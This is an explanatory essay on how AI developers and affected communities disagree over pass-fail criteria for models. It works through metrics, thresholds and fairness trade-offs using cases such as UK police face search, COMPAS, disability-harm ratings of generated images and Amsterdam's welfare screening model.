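# Settling disputes between AI developers and affected communities over pass-fail criteria for models

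## What a pass-fail criterion contains and who sets it

A pass-fail criterion is a rule for deciding from an AI model's test results whether the model is good enough to use. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, normally writes and applies the rule. A separate organisation, the deployer, often uses the model, as when a police force buys software from a company. The affected community is the people who bear the consequences, whether or not they use the model themselves, such as patients whose scans it analyses or people whose photographs it searches. They sometimes look at the developer's own test results and conclude that a model that passed should have failed, or the reverse. Both sides may be reading the figures correctly but applying different rules to them.

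UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in a national database, according to the journalists Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, tested the search software for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). In 3,513 searches, the person pictured was in the reference set of about 180,000 images, and the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of them. NPL ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the set, so any match was wrong. The software gives each candidate a similarity score and can leave out candidates below a chosen cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.8, it still returned a wrong candidate in 0.04% of these searches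 for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

The software would pass a criterion that the right image must come first in at least 99% of searches, since it scored 99.91%. It would fail a criterion that, at a cut-off of 0.8, no ethnic group may have wrong matches at more than twice the rate of any other, because the rate for Black subjects is more than a hundred times the rate for White subjects. Officials also described the test results differently. The Home Office said that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", while Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, spoke of "historical bias in the algorithm" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

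### The parts of a criterion

A full criterion has five parts: a definition of the harm, a metric, a test population, an acceptance threshold and a way to handle uncertainty. People can disagree about any of them.

The harm definition states which outcomes count as failures, and for whom. NPL took the view that any harm from a wrong match falls on the people in the database who turn up as candidates, and that the unknown person in the submitted picture is not directly affected. A campaigner might add the experience of being searched at all, which no test of matching accuracy would measure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to define harm, and their definitions differ a good deal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *Evaluating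 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its misuse threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A biological attack that killed 500 people would cross xAI's threshold but could fall below OpenAI's.

The metric is the quantity that stands in for the harm. For a model that flags cases, most metrics start from false positives, which are cases the model flags but shouldn't, and false negatives, which are cases it should flag but doesn't. In screening for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a false positive sends a healthy person for a needless examination, while a false negative can leave a cancer untreated. How many of each to expect depends on the base rate, the share of a group for which the thing being predicted is true. Uberti-Bona Marin,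 Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy on melanoma. They point out that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population, because the disease is rare.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 people have a melanoma, a base rate of 0.2%. A program that flags nobody is right about the other 9,980, so its accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct) is 99.8%. A model that catches 18 of the 20 melanomas but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, or 499 of them, has an accuracy of only 95.0%. Under a rule requiring at least 99% accuracy, the useless program passes and the model that finds most of the cancers fails. Recall, the share of real cases caught, reverses the ranking, at 90% for the model and zero for the program. The model's precision, the share of flagged cases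 that are real, is about 3.5% (18 of 517).

The low precision of 3.5% depends on the test population as much as on the model. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had a melanoma, the same model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 82%. If a developer tests on clinic patients and then sells to general practitioners, the measured precision will not match what the practitioners' patients experience.

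Test conditions can matter in the same way. Two studies of Essex Police's live face-recognition system, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, reached different findings on bias. University of Cambridge academics had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. NPL found no statistically significant bias at any of three settings, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The force paused its deployments after the Cambridge report, which arrived three months before NPL's.

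The word "threshold" can mean two different numbers, and disputes become hard to follow when people confuse them. The decision threshold is the score above which a model flags a case. The acceptance threshold is the measured value at which the model as a whole stops being acceptable. NPL's cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9 are decision thresholds. At 0.9, its test produced no wrong matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where there was someone to find. It also found Black subjects less often (87%) than White subjects (91%) or Asian subjects (98%), so the higher cut-off replaced a disparity in wrong matches with a much smaller disparity in correct ones.

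One example of an acceptance threshold is the national requirement that Essex Police cites for live face recognition, which is fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. If the cameras scan 20,000 faces in a day, this allows up to 19 false alerts. Because the limit is an average over everyone scanned, a system could meet it even if every false alert fell on members of one ethnic group.

The treatment of uncertainty determines the result when a test is too small to give a clear answer. NPL counts a system as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance test can favour the developer, because a large, real difference may not be statistically significant in a small sample. NPL notes that a cohort smaller than its 401 people would have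 had less power to detect a difference. A community might instead want the developer to have to show that the error rate is below the limit.

A stricter limit on false alerts takes a much larger test to verify. Suppose the limit is one false alert per 1,000 faces, and a test on 300 faces produces none. A system with a true rate of one in 100 would still produce no false alerts on 300 faces about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so at the usual 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take a test on about 3,000 faces with no false alerts.

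### Who sets criteria now

In the police case, the police set the threshold. NPL told police chiefs in September 2024 that the software was biased, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher decision threshold, which greatly reduced the problem. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its order the following month. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained the documents, mention no role in either decision for the people the software might wrongly match. The ICO complained that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

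Developers of the most capable general-purpose models usually set the criteria themselves. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies had begun to write capability thresholds, which name the abilities that make a model too dangerous without extra safeguards. At the time, companies often had no explicit risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

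Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases directly. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They noted that setting a risk threshold can include a public consultation, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

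Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and others joined them later. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found that twelve of these companies had published safety frameworks and six had not. They rated the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% to 100%. One criterion covers how a company decides its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A framework earns credit if it sets out a structured process for seeking public input, or conditions under which the company must seek input from regulators. The table shows each company's score on that criterion, its score for setting a risk tolerance in general, and its overall score.

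| Company | Public consultation or regulators' guidance | Setting a risk tolerance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 3% | 10% |
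| Cohere | 0% | 3% | 8% |

A zero for any one company is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with its competitors. Even Google DeepMind's 10% is generous as a measure of public consultation, because the company received it for saying that it draws on "relevant high-quality research" and on information from industry forums.

The ratings have limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that consults people without recording it there gets no credit. Their score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. Still, poor documentation is unlikely to explain twelve nearly identical scores.

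The same frameworks give outsiders little specific to dispute, because none expresses risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI, for example, says how many deaths it would consider severe, but it is unclear what chance of them it would accept. This matters more as laws begin to refer to the frameworks. California's SB-53 holds large developers to the frameworks they wrote themselves, with fines of up to $1 million for violations.

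### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, a class that includes many uses in policing, education, public services and medicine, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it does not specify a figure. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that accuracy here has a broad meaning, a system's capability to perform its intended task, and that the Act refers to accuracy metrics in the plural. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that the Act leaves largely to the developer.

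Selecting a metric means deciding how much worse one error is than another. A developer could multiply each false negative by some factor U before adding up the errors. In the invented melanoma example, the program that flags nobody makes 20 false negatives, while the model makes 2 false negatives and 499 false positives. The model scores better only if 20U is greater than 2U + 499, so a missed melanoma must count as at least roughly 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients would presumably put the figure far higher. Some people reject the exercise, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

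A developer using several metrics must also choose how to balance them. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). A melanoma classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, as does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses four melanomas in ten and the second misses one. Reporting precision and recall separately shows this difference, but each then needs its own acceptance threshold.

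The Act covers measurement in more detail, since it requires suitable test data, but much still depends on how the developer does the work. Developers commonly try to keep the proportions of relevant groups the same in training and test data. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset, so they often match each proportion separately and neglect the combinations. This can hide large differences, as with the police software, whose 5.5% rate of wrong matches for Black subjects is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Developers also choose how to estimate the uncertainty of a score, for instance by drawing many possible test sets from the same data and measuring how much the score varies.

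A criterion also needs an acceptance threshold. If the threshold is based on comparison with human experts, the developer must decide whether the model has to match the average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on the model's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a model that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that only assists general practitioners could be less accurate and still worth having. The developer must also decide whether every subgroup has to meet the threshold, and how much of the range of uncertainty has to lie above it.

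In most cases developers may assess their own compliance if they document their metrics, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups. Some products, probably including melanoma detectors, need an outside assessment. The harmonised standards now in preparation will probably guide procedure without setting acceptable levels. None of this binds developers yet, because an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

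### How little the research literature supplies

Developers and communities can't rely on published research to supply a threshold. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Only 213 of them (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of what threshold would be appropriate. Some criteria were too vague to apply, such as the idea that a good explanation should be "sparse". The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. Its collection ended in February 2024, so newer measures may do better.

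Most of the stated criteria concern parity between groups. Exact parity is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb. The best known is the disparate impact rule, under which the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

A rule like this sets an acceptance threshold but not the metric it applies to, as the police results show. Among searches for people who were not in the reference set, 94.5% ended without a wrong match when the person was Black and 99.96% when the person was White. The first rate is about 95% of the second, which would satisfy an 80% rule. But the rate of wrong matches was more than a hundred times as high for Black subjects as for White subjects.

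Affected people do not always want a stricter bar. Black women have an obvious reason to want one for police face searches, but a patient who would otherwise wait months to see a dermatologist might accept a screening model with many more false alarms than its developer considers tolerable. Other people want no model at all. Someone who objects to police searching millions of custody photographs by machine objects even when the search finds the right person, so a lower false positive rate would not answer that objection.

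## Working out what the two sides disagree about

When a developer passes a model that the people it affects would fail, the two sides may disagree about what counts as harm, how to measure it, how much of it is tolerable, what the evidence shows, who should bear the errors, or whether the model should exist at all. A single dispute often mixes several of these disagreements. Separating them before paying for more tests is useful because better tests can settle questions of fact, but not value judgments such as how many needless examinations are acceptable to catch one cancer early.

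### Sorting a dispute

Each kind of disagreement has a question that tends to bring it out.

| Subject of the dispute | Question for both sides | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which outcomes do you count as failures, and for whom? | Adding the missing outcome to the criterion, or giving a verdict under each definition |
| Measurement | If this number improved, would people suffer less of the harm? | Checking the metric against what happens to people |
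| Tolerance | If you both accepted the figures, what is the worst result you would allow? | Negotiation, comparison with current practice, or a decision by a body with authority |
| Evidence | What test result would change your verdict? | A new test whose design both sides accept beforehand |
| Who bears the errors | Would you accept the same number of errors if they fell on other people? | A more accurate model if one is possible, otherwise a choice of which error to equalise |
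| Existence | Would you accept the model if it made no mistakes? | A political or legal decision |

The first question should be whether anyone would reject the model even if it were flawless. If someone would, lowering its error rates won't address that person's objection. Otherwise, each side writes out the five parts of its criterion. They then change the developer's criterion into the community's, one part at a time, and note which change flips the verdict. If the verdict flips only after two parts are changed together, both parts are in dispute.

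The UK police's face-search software can be judged by how often the right image comes first or by how many wrong matches it makes for each ethnic group. Both criteria rely on NPL's figures, so the two sides do not dispute the evidence. The software would still pass if the first requirement rose from 99% to 99.9%, but it fails when wrong matches are counted by ethnic group. The two sides therefore disagree about which errors matter and who bears them, and a larger test of the same sort would not bring them closer to agreement.

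Some disputes are partly about evidence and partly about values. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) discusses a lender's model that the White House cited as an example of discrimination because it charged a graduate of a historically Black university more. The study behind the claim used three invented loan applicants, identical except that they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. A New York University degree has a higher average commercial value, so the comparison cannot separate race from earning prospects. Bambauer and Zarsky ask what the model would offer a graduate of the University of Idaho, a mostly white university whose students have similar entry credentials and career prospects to Howard's. Testing more invented applicants could answer that question, but it could not determine whether higher prices for Black borrowers are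 unfair in themselves, or only if those borrowers default less often than others on the same terms.

A dispute about measurement can be easier to resolve, because the metric may fail by the developer's own standards. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a medical algorithm that estimated how sick patients were from their past healthcare costs. Black patients more often went without treatment, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients. A hospital that wants to treat the sickest people has no reason to defend that metric.

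Other metrics are accurate but don't measure what the community is worried about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that 79% relied on pass-fail proportions. In one such test, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often users made such requests in a large collection of real chats, and estimated that the model would wrongly comply with a sexual request in 1.15% of all queries and a violent one in 0.12%. A developer comparing refusal rates would see similar results for the two categories, even though a parent worried about what children encounter would find the sexual failures about ten times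 as common. The estimate is rough, since the people in that collection may not be typical users.

### Reading costs from a decision threshold

A model's decision threshold often hides a disagreement about tolerance. The threshold implies how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, even if nobody discussed the comparison.

The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases scoring 0.7 are real, and likewise for every other score. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each compared with the correct decision for the same person. Flagging a case with score s is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so its expected cost is (1 − s) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of s × C_FN. It makes sense to flag whenever flagging costs less. At the threshold t, the two options cost the same:

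(1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN

C_FP / C_FN = t / (1 − t)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the threshold from the same point of indifference. A threshold of 0.5 means the two errors count equally. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 5/6, or about 0.83. If a miss is five times as bad, it should be 1/6, or about 0.17. In the invented melanoma example, the break-even ratio of 28 would mean flagging anyone whose chance of having the disease is above about 3.4%.

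People who find it hard to name a threshold may find it easier to say how many times worse one kind of error is than the other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking experts in the field for plausible bounds on this ratio, and affected people can give bounds too. The paper warns against inferring the ratio from the distribution of a model's scores, which would make the seriousness of missing a cancer depend on the model.

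Suppose a company sells a model that flags students for cheating. The company thinks a false accusation is one to three times as bad as a missed cheat, so it would accept thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75. The students think it is five to ten times as bad, so they would accept thresholds from 0.83 to 0.91. These ranges do not overlap, so testing the model's accuracy would not settle the dispute. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a plain cost threshold forces a yes or no in every case. The two sides could instead agree that a teacher decides the cases scoring between 0.75 and 0.83, which the company would always flag and the students never would.

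Perfect calibration is unlikely in practice, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) acknowledges. If only 60% of the cases that score 0.8 are real, a developer who sets the threshold at 0.8 may believe that a false alarm counts four times as much as a miss, when the true ratio is 1.5. The formula does not apply at all to some models, such as the police software, whose cut-off of 0.8 is a similarity score rather than the probability that two pictures show the same person.

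### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over who bears a model's errors began in 2016 over COMPAS, the company Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of everyone the tool had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and compared the scores of pretrial defendants with their later criminal records.

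ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a defendant as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high risk. A reoffender is someone with a new arrest within two years, a definition ProPublica took from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. The results below cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged.

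| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who reoffended) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been flagged. Northpointe used a different row of the same table to reply that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group reoffended. The company, now called Equivant, still objects in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates.

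### Why the error rates cannot all match

A short derivation shows why Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting the tool. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, and TPR its true positive rate (recall), which equals one minus the false negative rate. Let PPV be its positive predictive value (precision).

In a group of N people there are pN real cases, of which the model flags TPR × pN. It also wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N of the others. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives:

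(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. It gives 44.8% for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and 23.5% for White defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523).

Suppose Northpointe had redesigned the tool so that precision and recall were both 60% in each group. The last two terms would be the same for Black and White defendants, but p/(1 − p) would still differ, so the false positive rate would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

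A model that never wrongly flagged anyone would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups. But if it still missed the same share of reoffenders in each, an unflagged person from the group with the higher base rate would be more likely to reoffend than one from the other group. When base rates differ, only perfect prediction makes every measure match.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, scores cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups both for people who will reoffend and for people who will not. Coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores,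 including a judge's own estimate, so replacing COMPAS with human predictions would not avoid the problem.

Somebody therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, as Amsterdam had to for its welfare screening model. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one. Chouldechova calculates that a model that lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, while also holding precision at the White level, would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group.

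The choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, the gap in false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend got, on average, about two and a half more months than White defendants who did not reoffend. If a flag brought extra support instead, White reoffenders would have the stronger complaint, because the tool fails to flag nearly half of them.

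Bambauer and Zarsky argue that where the law sets no priorities, an algorithm is fair enough if its trade-offs are well considered. This standard would protect developers from critics who pick out whichever measure the model fails. But it lets the developer choose the trade-offs, so people who would have chosen differently still have a complaint.

### What else was in dispute

The COMPAS dispute also involved tolerance. Critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and should have counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. ProPublica tried this and found that Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Chouldechova adds that such a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. With calibrated scores, a ratio of 2.6 implies flagging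 defendants whose probability of reoffending is above 0.28, and a ratio of 15 implies a threshold of about 0.06. A defendant of average risk in either group would exceed both thresholds. Defendants, who suffer the harm from false alarms, might well reject those estimates.

One of the factual questions was whether the racial gap merely reflected criminal history. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so these factors explain only part of the gap.

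Another factual question was whether ProPublica had prepared its data correctly. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, examined when defendants received their scores and found an important mistake in the datasets used to study reoffending within two years. Such a correction can matter to one side's argument and not the other's. If a dataset contains too many reoffenders, the base rate and precision will be too high, but the false positive rate need not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

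Another problem was that both sides counted arrests when they wanted to predict crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "did not reoffend" rows probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, every figure in the table could be misleading. More arrest records would not correct this, but a measure of offending that did not depend on arrests might.

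Finally, some people object to holding anyone in jail because of a prediction. Bambauer and Zarsky treat the fairness of passing judgment at all as a preliminary question. To meet this objection, a court would have to stop using predicted risk, whether the prediction came from a better COMPAS or from a judge working unaided.

### When the two sides define harm differently

In the COMPAS case, both sides at least agreed that a wrong flag was an error. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, studied a case where the developer's test does not measure the harm at all. Companies that offer image generators often use a toxicity detector, a separate model that checks pictures for hate, violence, sexual content and similar material. The researchers collected prompts in which people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision described how they wanted to appear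 in everyday scenes. They ran 400 prompts from each community through three image generators, producing 2,400 pictures.

Standard detectors classified every picture as safe, but 32.2% of the pictures for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism were harmful under guidelines written for each community. The guidelines rule out, for example, mechanical-looking eyes, incorrect use of canes, and adults with dwarfism who look like children or fantasy characters. A company could truthfully report that its generator had passed, while a person with dwarfism could fail it based on the same pictures.

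Agreeing to use the community's definition of harm would not be enough to settle this dispute, because the developer could still lack a reliable automatic test for it. When Xu and colleagues gave the guidelines to existing models, most did worse than random guessing. Guessing would have produced an F1 score of 0.32 for the blind and low-vision pictures and 0.38 for the dwarfism pictures, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero on both. Breaking the guidelines into yes-or-no questions helped considerably, raising the older GPT-4o to 0.78 on dwarfism. No method got beyond about 0.50 for the blind and low-vision pictures with the small training sets in the main experiments, though newer models may do better.

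The 32.2% and 37.5% figures come from disability experts, who were chosen mainly to spare community members from looking at offensive pictures. The experts were researchers with long-standing ties to each community, and two advocacy organisations helped to check and refine the guidelines. Ordinary members of either community might have judged the pictures differently.

### Whether differences in harm ratings are noise

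A developer might object that people rate harm inconsistently, so an apparent difference between groups may only reflect careless or random answers. If so, averaging over more raters would fix the problem, and there would be no disagreement about values to resolve.

The disability study is some evidence against this. Three experts labelled the same 100 pictures, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.65 for the blind and low-vision pictures and 0.97 for the dwarfism pictures. People can evidently apply a community's definition consistently once someone has written it down. But the experts worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement does not show that community members agree with one another.

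Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, gave raters a definition of each quality but no such guidelines. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot responses on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Differences this large would be unlikely in a sample of this size if participants had answered at random.

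But the results also give the objection some support. Of gender, age, politics and ethnicity, only gender had a statistically significant effect on toxicity ratings. Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group. Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but that figure is unsurprisingly high because it counts any difference on a five-point scale.

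Training language models on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on the majority's verdict on each response. This is hard to explain if the minority's ratings were only noise, although keeping every rating also gives a model more examples to learn from.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected many more ratings from each person, which makes it easier to tell consistent differences from random ones. They started with more than 62,000 machine-written requests to an AI system, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150, most of them borderline. Each of 100 Americans then rated all 150 from 0 to 100.

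Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% once the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and men and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race was not a significant predictor by itself. A person's group memberships are therefore a poor guide to how they will judge a particular request.

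Knowing how the person has rated other requests is more useful. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the ratings of 100 requests and had it predict ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings and about 20 when it was given the individual's own. Random variation alone could not have produced this improvement, because it would not carry over from one set of requests to another. Some of the improvement may come from people using the scale differently, such as one person giving high numbers to everything, so the improvement may overstate how much they disagree about harm itself.

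Yu and colleagues go further in their review of benchmarks, stating that systematic disagreement between demographic groups "is signal, not noise". They base this on the study by Ali and colleagues, which shares two authors with the review, so the review adds little independent support. Together, the studies suggest that much of the disagreement is real, but more of it is between individuals than between demographic groups.

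Averaging over more raters reduces random disagreement but not systematic differences between groups, so the verdict can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men consider a response toxic, and a response fails if most raters call it toxic. On a large panel of half men and half women, about 52.5% would call it toxic and it would fail. On a large panel that was 80% men, the figure would be about 48% and it would pass. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same proportions would make each percentage more precise, but the two panels would still reach different verdicts.

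## A dispute followed to its end: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam's dispute over a model for screening welfare applications involved nearly all the kinds of disagreement a developer and a community can have. It ran from 2021, when city staff showed their plan to welfare recipients, to 2024, when the city council agreed to end the project. The city both developed and deployed the model. It released code, documents and test results, so outsiders can check many of the arguments against the figures.

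The city began designing the model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), in 2019. The fullest history is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city. Officials wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead of caseworkers, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. They predicted it would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

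Officials also wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using a type of model that lets staff see which characteristics raised a score. A score above 0.56 flagged the application as "investigation-worthy", and a member of staff then checked whether it needed investigating.

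### The advice to stop

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that using year of birth to predict fraud discriminated by age. It also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

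The city changed the model instead. It removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The Participation Council stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The council was the only one of the four to oppose it, and the only one that represented the people to be screened.

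Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought the group had "too much emotion" and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that they had distrusted the plan from the start. But the council's advice also made a specific claim about proportionality, which removing age from the model did not address.

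### Which group the first model treated worse

The city tested its first model in May 2022 and found bias against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four measures. A flag counts as wrong if human experts decided the application did not need investigating.

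| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who should not have been flagged (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

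Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and 177 of those flags were wrong. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, and 137 of those were wrong. A flag was therefore more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

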